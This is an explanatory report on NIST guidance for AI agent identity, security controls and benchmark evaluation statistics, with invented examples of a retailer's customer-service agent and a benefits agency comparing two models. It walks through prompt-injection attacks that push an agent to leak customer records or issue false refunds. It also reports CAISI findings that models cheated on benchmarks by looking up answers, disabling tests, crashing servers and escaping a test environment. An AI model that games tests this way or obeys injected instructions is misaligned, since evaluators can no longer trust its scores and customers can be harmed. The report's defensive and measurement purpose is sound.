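The work on identity is more concrete. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, is planning a project on how organizations can identify agents and control their access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

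NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns against giving an agent an employee's password, which would be the easiest way for Alderway to start its agent. The post says shared credentials let an agent impersonate its user and make it unclear who is accountable for an action. If the agent sent a customer's address to a stranger, Alderway couldn't tell from the login whether a person or the software was responsible.

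Alderway should instead give the agent its own account, with a named manager responsible for it. When the agent acts for a particular employee, the record should identify both of them. OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar, can handle much of this:

1. A manager approves a set of permissions for the agent.
2. An authorization server issues a token, a digital pass that states what the agent may do, with which service, and until when.
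3. The agent presents the token whenever it asks for a record or a refund.
4. The service checks the token, allows or refuses the request, and logs the result.

Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. In its blog post, NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and describes a way to tie a token to a secret key so that a stolen copy is useless without the key.

Booth and colleagues also want to know how to make logs tamper-proof and how to record an agent's intent as well as its actions. Intent is harder to record because a model's explanation of what it did may be wrong. The messages it read and the requests it made are better evidence of intent.

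To revoke the agent's permission, Alderway would disable the account and cancel its tokens. Some services accept a token until it expires, even after the account is disabled. If the agent handles a message every five seconds, it could handle up to 120 more messages with a ten-minute token, and more than half a million with a 30-day one. Revoking permission also can't retrieve emails the agent has already sent.

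The project covers agents that organizations run for themselves but not yet outside agents, so it won't help Alderway decide whether to trust a customer's AI assistant that writes in to change a delivery address. In late 2026, the project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, included a summary of the comments, and NIST was inviting more but had not yet published the planned practice guide.

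### Seven controls and the evidence for them

A written policy shows what Alderway meant to do, but an auditor will also want proof that the controls work. The example selection below is based on SP 800-53, and its settings are invented.

| Control | What Alderway does | What an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Service identification (IA-09) | Gives the agent its own account and ten-minute tokens | The account list, the responsible manager's name, and a sample token's permissions and expiry time |
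| Least privilege (AC-06) | Lets the agent open only the record that matches the sender's verified address | The permission settings, and a test in which the agent requests another record and the database refuses |
| Preventing data theft (SC-07(10)) | Blocks replies to any address that isn't on the customer's record | The mail rule and a blocked test message |
| Access enforcement (AC-03) | Requires a person to approve refunds over $100 | A sample of decisions, including some refusals, with the time spent on each |
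| Event logging (AU-02) | Records each message, lookup, reply and refund where the agent can't edit the log | One refund traced from the customer's email to the payment |
| Real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)) | Sends an alert after repeated refused requests or an unusual number of refunds | A test alert and a record of who responded, and when |
| Account management (AC-02) | Practices switching the agent off | The timed result of the latest drill, with proof that old tokens stopped working |

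Alderway should repeat these tests when the vendor changes the model. NIST warns in the overlay outline that even a minor configuration change can significantly alter a predictive system's behavior, and the same caution makes sense for an agent.

Suppose a message arrives with hidden instructions to send 500 customer records to an outside address, and the model follows them. The database rejects the request because the token covers only one record. If the agent tries to send that record to the outside address, the mail rule blocks it, so the attacker gets no customer data even though the attack on the model succeeded. The blocked attempts trigger an alert, and a manager disables the account.

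An attacker who asks for less might do better. If a customer with a real $90 order manipulates the agent with a message into refunding it without a return, every control in the table allows the payment. Fifty such refunds would cost Alderway $4,500. A daily limit on total refunds would reduce the loss, and monitoring might reveal the pattern, but the first few refunds would probably go through.

### Whether ordinary controls are enough

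In January 2026 CAISI published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which drew about 400 submissions. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 substantive replies in *Securing AI Agent Systems* and found that respondents most often said NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were among them. CAISI's own report on the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), also found wide agreement that basic security principles still apply, though they need adapting.

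The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that models can't reliably separate data from instructions, so it may be impossible to remove prompt injection completely (FDD, 2026). This is the case for new controls. In one sample control from its overlay outline, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software checks for SQL injection. This is sensible for predictive AI, but such familiar methods can fall short against prompt injection. Database commands follow a fixed grammar, and programmers can keep them separate from the data. An injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence, such as "Please send the invoice to my accountant", which looks the same whether a customer or a thief wrote it.

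The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ordinary controls can't stop the model from following a hostile email, but they can limit the consequences. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and two security companies told NIST that agents need at least one layer outside the model that enforces fixed rules, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. The database and mail rules that protected Alderway's records work this way and require no new technology.

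Ordinary controls are weakest when the agent is allowed to take the harmful action, as with the $90 refund. One reader commenting on NIST's blog post argued that permissions limit what an agent can access but not how it uses that access. Human clerks also make bad refunds, but an attacker who finds wording that works on an agent can reuse it with almost no effort.

A newer kind of control would make the agent's permissions depend on what it has just read. Booth and colleagues include this in their plan, where the origins of prompts and data would be tracked to help decide what an agent may do. For example, Alderway's agent could lose permission to issue refunds after opening a message from an unknown sender. This is difficult because the system would have to follow untrusted text through every summary and stored note, since an instruction can survive in either.

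Incident rules may also need to change. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST the existing federal definitions don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm.

For a narrow job like Alderway's, ordinary controls probably provide most of the protection needed, if the company applies them to the agent as strictly as it would to an outsider. They would provide less protection with a general office assistant, because nobody can list all its tasks in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege when an agent's actions are hard to predict.

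### The cost for a small company

NIST assumes in the overlay outline that an organization has already implemented the moderate baseline. That baseline contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements, which a federal agency may have but a 45-person retailer almost certainly doesn't. NIST says it will revisit this assumption and has asked for alternatives. NIST also lets organizations use as many or as few of the overlay suggestions as they like, but Alderway would still need to know which few matter most.

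Several of the seven controls, such as a separate account, narrow permissions and the mail rule, are mainly settings. Human approval takes more staff time. If the agent handles 400 messages a day and a person spends two minutes approving each reply, approval takes more than 13 hours a day, and the agent saves little. If only 12 refunds a day need approval, it takes 24 minutes. Limiting approvals also makes people more likely to read each request. NIST warns in the blog post that people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading.

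Alderway also depends on its vendor, because it can't add separate accounts or log export itself if the product lacks them. It should check for both before buying. A practice guide with a working example would help. Trade groups asked NIST for such reference implementations, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and the identity project is supposed to produce one.

ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam take the concern seriously but don't think large firms are capturing the process now, because the replies to NIST came from companies in many different parts of the market. They worry more that NIST could favor one design for agent identity, because every other company would then have to build to it and the firm behind it would gain a lasting advantage.

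They also expect insurers, like courts and government buyers, to treat voluntary guidance as a benchmark. An insurer could ask Alderway for evidence of a control that NIST only suggested. If NIST ranked the controls by how much risk each removes for its cost, a small company could more easily justify implementing seven of them instead of 300.

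## Planning and running a benchmark test

Security controls limit the harm an AI system can do, but a buyer also needs to know whether the system performs its task well. Benchmarks are a common way to find out. NIST gives advice on running them in AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI based partly on its experience testing advanced models with American AI organizations.

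NIST released AI 800-2 as a draft on 30 January 2026 and appears not to have issued a revised or final version since, but institutes abroad already cite it. The international network for AI measurement (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In that document, NAAIMES (2026) leaves tests of AI agents out of scope and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other texts, for advice on them.

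The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and it covers three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. For example, suppose a state agency is choosing between two models, Model A and Model B, to answer the public's questions about food aid and unemployment benefits. The agency, the models and all their figures are invented.

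### Choosing a benchmark that fits the question

CAISI recommends that evaluators first write down what they want to measure and how people will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). For example, a benefits agency might replace "Is this model good at benefits?", which is too vague to test, with "Which model gives more correct answers to the questions people send us?"

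The agency also has to choose whether to measure typical or extreme behavior. CAISI notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The agency's worst case might be telling an eligible family that it doesn't qualify, because the family may then never apply. An average score would give that mistake the same weight as a wrong office address.

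The evaluator then selects benchmarks and records what each one actually measures, and whether it measures the objective directly or is only a proxy for it. The agency has three options:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A general-knowledge exam | Recall of facts from many subjects | Poor proxy |
| A public set of legal questions | Applying written rules to a case | Better proxy, but with the wrong rules |
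| 500 past enquiries, with answers checked by caseworkers | The job itself | Direct, but expensive to prepare |

The agency chooses the past enquiries, which means it has to build a test. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft covers this task. The agency should date every answer, because food-aid amounts change each October and last year's correct answer may now be wrong.

### Settings that change the score

A benchmark leaves some details of a test open, so the evaluator has to write a protocol. The draft gives four principles for designing one. *Comparability* means that score differences should come from the models. *External validity* means that the result should hold in real use. The other two are *cost control* and *performance optimization*, which means getting good performance out of each model.

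These principles can conflict. Giving both models the same prompt makes the comparison simple, but the wording may suit one of them better. Tuning a prompt for each model shows what each can do, but the result depends partly on how much effort the staff put into each prompt.

The agency has to make at least five choices:

| Setting | Options | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One wording for both models, or one for each | Small changes in wording can change the answers |
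| Software around the model | The model alone, or with a search tool for the benefits manual | The public will use the whole product |
| Internet access | None, selected sites, or the open web | A model may find the test answers online |
| Budget | A limit on tokens, tool calls, time or money | More reasoning can raise both scores and costs |
| Trials | One attempt per question, or several | More attempts reduce uncertainty but cost more |

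The score also depends on the harness, the program that runs the test. More than two dozen harnesses exist, and they tally scores differently, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. To compare two models, the agency should therefore run both itself in the same harness rather than compare scores from their developers, even if those scores are for the same benchmark.

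Perlitz et al. (2024) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that removing a low-ranked model from a benchmark can change which model ranks first. This can happen when a leaderboard scores models by how often they beat the others, because a model that gained most from beating the removed one loses that advantage.

### How two fair tests can disagree

Suppose the agency runs its 500 questions twice. In one run, each model may use up to 1,000 tokens per question (a token is a word or part of a word), including those it uses for reasoning. In the other, the limit is 8,000. These are the illustrative results:

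| Limit per question | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 410 (82%) | 375 (75%) |
| 8,000 tokens | 415 (83%) | 440 (88%) |

Model B reasons at length before it answers. Under the tighter limit it ran out of tokens on 80 questions, which the agency marked wrong, and with the looser limit it got 65 of those right. Either limit is defensible, since the tight one suits a service that must be quick and cheap and the loose one shows more of what each model can do. But if an official reported only one run, the model they recommended would depend on which run it was.

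Extra reasoning isn't always worth paying for. In a comparison of six agents on 300 business tasks, the most accurate configurations cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as efficient alternatives that performed about as well, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

The agency could probably afford Model B, though. Suppose that under the looser limit Model A uses 600 tokens per question on average and Model B uses 2,500, and that both cost $10 per million tokens. Over two million questions a year, Model B would cost $38,000 more and give about 100,000 more correct answers, or 38 cents for each additional correct answer. Waiting time could be a bigger problem. At 100 tokens a second, Model B would take 25 seconds on average and up to 80 seconds for a hard question.

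If the agency thinks people will wait 30 seconds, the right limit is 3,000 tokens, which neither run tested. The agency couldn't use its written objective to choose a limit because the objective didn't mention waiting time. It should add a time limit and decide on the settings before it sees any more scores, because somebody who chooses the settings afterwards can pick ones that make a particular system win.

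### Letting another model mark the answers

Computers can easily score multiple-choice answers, but the agency's models answer in sentences. Two correct answers may share almost no words, and language models are the best automatic tools for recognizing that they mean the same thing. Many evaluators therefore use a "judge" model to compare each answer with the answer key.

A judge's mistakes matter most when they favor one model. If it wrongly accepts 2% of Model A's answers and 8% of Model B's, the errors give Model B a six-point advantage, which is more than its lead in the second run. The agency could check for this by having caseworkers mark a sample of answers from both models, without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided.

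A company may also withdraw the model used as the judge. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) faced this risk when it tested whether models steer homebuyers toward different neighborhoods by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) warns that losing the judge could break the whole test and recommends a documented plan for replacing it. If the agency keeps the answers that its caseworkers marked, it can use them to check the new judge.

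### Leaked answers and broken tasks

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions and answers. The agency's past enquiries are less likely to have this problem than a public benchmark, unless it has published them on its website as frequently asked questions. To check, the agency could write 50 new questions of similar difficulty and see whether either model does much worse on them. In July 2026 NIST started a test program that keeps its data hidden from models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

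Faults in the test can also make a good model look bad, so the draft includes a practice on debugging. Researchers at Princeton University found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Because of these errors, an agent could solve a task, be justifiably confident in its answer, and still be marked wrong. When the researchers used only verified tasks, almost every agent scored better at judging its own chances of success.

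Automatic scoring may not reveal faults like these. NFHA found invented facts and faulty prompt templates only when people read the raw data. The agency should do the same, starting with the questions that both models got wrong, where an error in the answer key would probably show up.

### Models that exploit the test

An AI agent can use its tools to get a high score without doing the task as intended. CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for such cases, and NIST published the findings in December 2025. CAISI calls it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. It distinguishes *solution contamination*, in which the model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, from *grader gaming*, in which it exploits a flaw in the scoring.

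| Benchmark | Task | How models cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking exercises with a hidden "flag" to find | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | At least 0.2% |
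| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploiting known security flaws | Crashed the server instead of using the flaw | At least 4.8% |

The percentages are the share of logs in which cheating led to a successful solution. They are small, but cheating can account for a larger share of a model's score. If a model passed 20% of the tasks in a test, and passed 4.8% of all the tasks by cheating, almost a quarter of its passes would be false.

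CAISI found these cases with an AI tool that reads transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. CAISI recommends using such tools to extend human review, because reading thousands of long transcripts by hand would be very slow. It gives the rates as lower bounds, so the true rates may be higher.

Its definition doesn't depend on whether the model broke an explicit rule or "knew" that it was cheating. That seems right for measurement, because a false pass distorts the score whatever the reason. A buyer may separately care whether a model ignores the spirit of its instructions.

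Other evaluators had found similar behavior, according to NIST's background to the study. The testing company Scale AI found that models looked up benchmark answers online. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, where many of the benchmarks were stored, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tasks, which the models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. CAISI's rates are for models from 2025 or earlier and may therefore understate the problem with newer ones.

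CAISI also advises closing loopholes in the tasks, stating the rules clearly in the prompt, and agreeing for each benchmark on what agents may do. Blocking a website helps only if agents can't get around the block. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, according to reports cited by PYMNTS.

The agency's models have fewer tools, but they could still exploit a careless scoring rule. If the judge accepts any answer that contains no false statement, a model could reply "You may qualify, so please call us" to all 500 questions and get a perfect score. The agency should require each answer to include the specific fact the person asked for. It should also let the models search the benefits manual but not the open web, since consulting the manual is part of the job.

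### What the report should disclose

CAISI advises evaluators to report the uncertainty in their scores, for example with confidence intervals. NIST covers statistical models for this in a separate report, AI 800-3. CAISI acknowledges that these estimates may not reflect the choice of settings. The agency's two runs could both have narrow margins of error and still rank different models first. The agency should therefore publish both runs, with the settings for each.

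The draft also recommends considering releasing results for individual questions as well as totals, and describes publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. Outsiders could check the transcripts for cheating or faulty marking. But a published question may end up in the next model's training data, and real enquiries contain personal details. The agency could publish 50 questions with names and other identifying details removed, and keep the other 450 private for future tests.

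Finally, CAISI wants evaluators to qualify their claims. "Model B is 88% accurate on benefits" would be too broad. A better claim would be: "With up to 8,000 tokens per question and access to our manual, Model B correctly answered 440 of 500 past enquiries in English, and Model A 415. We did not test other languages or follow-up questions." A neighboring state could also see from the longer version which parts of the test it would have to repeat.

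### When a benchmark is the wrong instrument

According to Smith, automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with stable answers that evaluators can verify. They are less useful for subjective qualities, changing conditions and work that people and AI do together.

The agency's test would show whether an answer is correct, but not whether an applicant understands it. Real applicants also leave out important facts, such as a second job, and a good adviser would ask about them. To study these problems, the agency would need to watch people use the system. To find out whether caseworkers make fewer mistakes with a model's help, it would have to compare caseworkers who have the model with others who don't. NIST's separate draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, covers that question.

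### What commenters wanted changed

CAISI doesn't plan to publish the comments it received, so the only ones that are easy to find are those that commenters posted themselves. These aren't enough to establish what commenters as a whole thought.

Researchers at Princeton University supported the three-stage structure but thought the draft focused too much on capability. They had tested 14 advanced models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, though they called the findings preliminary. They wanted evaluators to run each task several times, reword the prompts, and measure how serious the failures are. The draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

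The benefits example supports their case for repeated runs. A model that is right 88% of the time might always fail the same 60 questions, and the agency could then send those topics to its staff. Or it might have a 12% chance of failing each question. It would then answer only about 53% of the questions correctly in all five runs, and the agency couldn't predict which answers would be wrong. One run can't distinguish these two cases. At the prices above, five runs of Model B would cost about $63, so the agency has little reason to skip them. Expense is a more serious objection for agents that work on each task for hours.

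NFHA and 17 other civil society groups argued that a well-run test can miss discrimination if detecting it isn't one of the objectives. They asked NIST to include tests for different treatment of people in protected groups and for unequal outcomes. They also wanted legal and compliance staff to help set objectives, and higher standards for areas such as housing, lending and healthcare.

A test for different treatment is fairly easy to add to a benchmark. The agency could send the same enquiry under names associated with different ethnic groups and compare the answers. Unequal outcomes are harder to measure, because they depend on who uses the service and what people do after reading the answer. The groups also recommended human review, field tests and monitoring after release, which could supply some of this information.

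The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises the problem of readers who use evaluation results for purposes such as certification, legal compliance and insurance. The organization asked NIST to address certification and to recognize that many of these readers aren't technical. For example, NIST's own test was designed to find the better of two models and set no minimum standard, so an insurer would be wrong to read "88%" as proof that Model B was safe to use.

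## Calculating how far a benchmark score can be trusted

The benefits agency's Model B answered 440 of 500 past enquiries correctly. A different 500 would probably have given a slightly different score, and so might the same 500 on another day. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues explain how to calculate this uncertainty. They argue that evaluators should openly adopt a statistical model by stating what they want to measure and how they assume the right and wrong answers came about.

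### Two kinds of accuracy

Most evaluators report one figure, the percentage of correct answers. Keller and colleagues separate two quantities that this figure might estimate:

- *Benchmark accuracy* is how well an AI model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark.
- *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of questions like those in the benchmark.

The percentage can be used to estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, the uncertainty comes only from the AI model, which may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. The uncertainty in generalized accuracy also comes from which questions happened to be included in the benchmark.

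Researchers disagree about how often benchmark accuracy is enough. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) considers it the right target for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) thinks evaluators rarely care about the particular questions, except in cases like a driving theory test whose questions are public. Wang's view fits the agency better, because next year's applicants will send new enquiries.

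### One set of answers, three standard errors

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions, five times each. The model always gets 60 of them right and always gets 20 wrong. On the other 20 it is right half the time. Its average score is (60 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 0.70, or 70%.

The standard error measures how far such a score typically falls from the quantity it estimates. Roughly, a 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either side of the score. To calculate the standard error, the evaluator needs two variances:

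- *Between questions*, some are easier than others. The average squared distance from 0.70 is (60 × 0.3² + 20 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.16.
- *Within questions*, the model is inconsistent. A question that it gets right with probability p contributes p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the 20 uncertain questions and zero for the rest. The average is 20 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.05.

The inconsistency averages out over all 500 answers, but the differences in difficulty average out over only the 100 questions, however many times the evaluator repeats them.

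| What the evaluator calculates | Formula | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 questions | √(0.05/500) | 1.0 point | 68% to 72% |
| Accuracy on the wider population | √(0.16/100 + 0.05/500) | 4.1 points | 62% to 78% |
| All 500 answers treated as independent | √(0.7 × 0.3/500) | 2.0 points | 66% to 74% |

The last row is wrong for both purposes. Two points would be correct for 500 different questions asked once each, but the evaluator has only 100 questions, and a fifth correct answer to an easy question gives almost no information about other questions. For the fixed set, the same formula wrongly counts stable differences in difficulty as random noise.

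Real data can look much like this. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem and prompt. On average, the models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. The usual pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

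An evaluator has to estimate the true probabilities. A single run can't separate the two variances, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs. Even five runs can mislead, because a model that gets a question right 87% of the time has about an even chance of getting it right in all five.

### More runs or more questions

In the example, running each question once would give a standard error of 4.6 points for the wider population. Running each question five times would reduce it to 4.1, and no number of runs could bring it below 4.0. Running 200 similar questions five times each would reduce it to 2.9. Zhou and colleagues also found that, for the median model, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by only about 14%.

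But adding a new question costs more than running an existing one again. On the benchmark studied, repeating questions became worthwhile once a new question cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer.

Repeated runs help more when an evaluator is comparing two models. If both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can pair their results, subtracting one from the other on each question, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that inconsistency between runs usually accounted for most of the remaining variation. On a programming benchmark with 164 questions, two models scoring around 50% would need to differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

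The agency can do this in a spreadsheet. Suppose Model B alone was right on 45 of the 500 enquiries and Model A alone on 20, which fits their totals of 440 and 415. The difference is 5 points, with a standard error of 1.6 from the paired calculation and 2.2 from the unpaired one. The paired interval is about 2 to 8 points, so Model B's lead is probably real for similar enquiries, at least with the settings of that run.

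### The mixed model in words and symbols

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It works with odds instead of percentages. A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of two effects:

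log(p_mq / (1 − p_mq)) = a_m + u_q, where u_q ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here p_mq is the probability that AI model m gets question q right. The model effect, a_m, describes the model's ability, and the question effect, u_q, describes how easy the question is. The question effects are "random" because the evaluator treats the questions as draws from a population in which easiness follows a bell curve with spread σ.

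| Question | Question effect | Stronger model (a = 1.4) | Weaker model (a = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | −2 | 35% | 17% |
| Typical | 0 | 80% | 60% |
| Easy | +3 | 99% | 97% |

The gap in ability is the same in every row, but it makes little difference on the easy question, which both models almost always get right. To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the probability of a correct answer over the whole bell curve. If σ is 2, the stronger model gets a typical question right 80% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is about 70%, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

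Fitting one statistical model to all the AI models' results lets the evaluator estimate each question's difficulty from all their answers. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency in answers to the same question. The UK AI Security Institute uses a broader version, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which adds levels for topics and domains so that results on one reasoning test can improve the estimate for another when data are scarce.

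In return, the evaluator has to make more assumptions. In this simple version, the assumptions are that question effects follow a bell curve, that a question is equally easy or hard for every AI model, and that answers are otherwise independent. If one model is strong in chemistry and weak in physics, the fitted formula will predict too few correct answers for it in chemistry and too many in physics. The evaluator can look for such patterns and add a term for subject. A question that strong models fail and weak ones pass may have a faulty answer key. A large gap between the GLMM's estimate of generalized accuracy and the plain average is also a warning sign, since Keller and colleagues found that the two were similar when the GLMM was correctly specified.

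These checks can miss a poor fit. The 100 questions in the earlier example fall into three clumps, not a bell curve. But a very wide bell curve would predict that about 59 questions come out right in all five runs, 20 wrong in all five and 21 mixed, and the three clumps would produce such similar results that the evaluator might never notice the difference. Assuming a bell curve would have little effect on the average here, but it could badly distort estimates of the difficulty of individual questions.

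### NIST's demonstration

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares the confidence intervals from three methods on GPQA-Diamond.

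| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with the spread of results divided by √(number of questions) | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| "Regression-free" averages over several runs per question | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| GLMM | Not part of the comparison | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

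The three methods gave similar scores, so the choice of method mainly affects how much certainty an evaluator can claim. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully report a significant lead on GPQA-Diamond without good evidence of a lead on similar science questions.

The GLMM also showed that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. People and models may struggle with different questions, or the ratings may be a poor measure of difficulty even for people.

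Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why the average score isn't enough. A set of models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task, but the models answered each question more consistently across runs. For a more precise measurement, extra questions would help more on the table task, and extra runs would help more on the logic task.

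CAISI uses a closely related formula in its own evaluations. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated the probability of success as a function of the model's capability minus the task's difficulty, and fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It chose this simple version partly because it predicted results well. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28. GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, an interval that overlaps DeepSeek's.

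The uncertainty reported with a benchmark score can be too low. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 for GPT-5.5 on a 30-problem mathematics test. The usual formula gives zero uncertainty when there are no mistakes, which may be reasonable for those 30 problems. But even if the model would fail one in ten similar problems, it would have about a 4% chance of getting a perfect score on a random set of 30.

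### Questions that nobody drew at random

Generalized accuracy depends on treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a population, but hardly any benchmark is a random sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic, had already based its formulas on a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on a website. They call treating these as a sample an idealization, so they also report results for the fixed set of problems.

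Questions also tend to come in groups. One reading benchmark in Miller's paper has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. If the 100 questions in the earlier example came from 20 passages, and the model did equally well on every question about the same passage, the standard error for the wider population would rise from 4.1 to 9.0 points.

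*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) extends this to benchmarks whose questions come from only two to ten sources. If each category has only one source, evaluators can't estimate from the benchmark alone how much scores would change with a different source, even if they add more questions from the same one. Where the groups aren't labeled, evaluators can try to find them by measuring how similar the questions are. Llewellyn and Gray do this for tests of resistance to attack in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*.

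The best reply to the objection is that anyone who uses a score to predict performance on new questions already assumes that they resemble the old ones. Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state this assumption, which lets readers judge whether it is reasonable but doesn't make it true. The interval accounts for chance in the selection of questions but not for bias in it, so it is safer to treat the interval as the minimum uncertainty. The agency is better placed than most because it could draw its 500 enquiries at random from last year's mail. Its interval would then apply to that year's mail, but it still wouldn't account for a change in the benefit rules.

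### Whether routine evaluations need this

Fitting a GLMM takes more work than calculating an average. Luettgau and colleagues rate their method as moderately difficult to set up and demanding to check, because the user has to confirm that the calculation settled on a stable answer and that the statistical model fits. They argue that conventional tests also need careful checking, but always produce a result and give little sign when it is inappropriate.

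A more serious problem is that the elaborate methods can fail. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested item response theory, the family of methods to which CAISI's capability scale belongs, in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Standard ways of fitting the statistical models became impractical on large benchmarks. Faster ways could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. A buyer may have only two models to compare, far fewer than the 22 in NIST's demonstration.

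Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the usual error bars for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations of small benchmarks with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports a similar advantage on a test of AI agents. The paper's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a simpler method that also allowed for groups.

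Free software reduces the work. Luettgau and colleagues released their software. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes another package, evalstats, which recommends methods for small evaluations and can correct for a judge model's errors. Its developers think the greater danger is the common practice of reporting no uncertainty at all. They did not run a user study, so it is unclear whether people who see good uncertainty intervals will take them into account.

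NIST calls the GLMM one promising approach and says there is no "one-size-fits-all formula". Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, also treats the choice of technique as less important than stating what quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. The agency is comparing two models on 500 enquiries, so averages over several runs and a paired comparison are probably enough. A GLMM is more useful to an organization that tests many models on the same questions, as CAISI does. NIST promised further publications on statistical models, but its list of CAISI announcements showed none by late November 2026.

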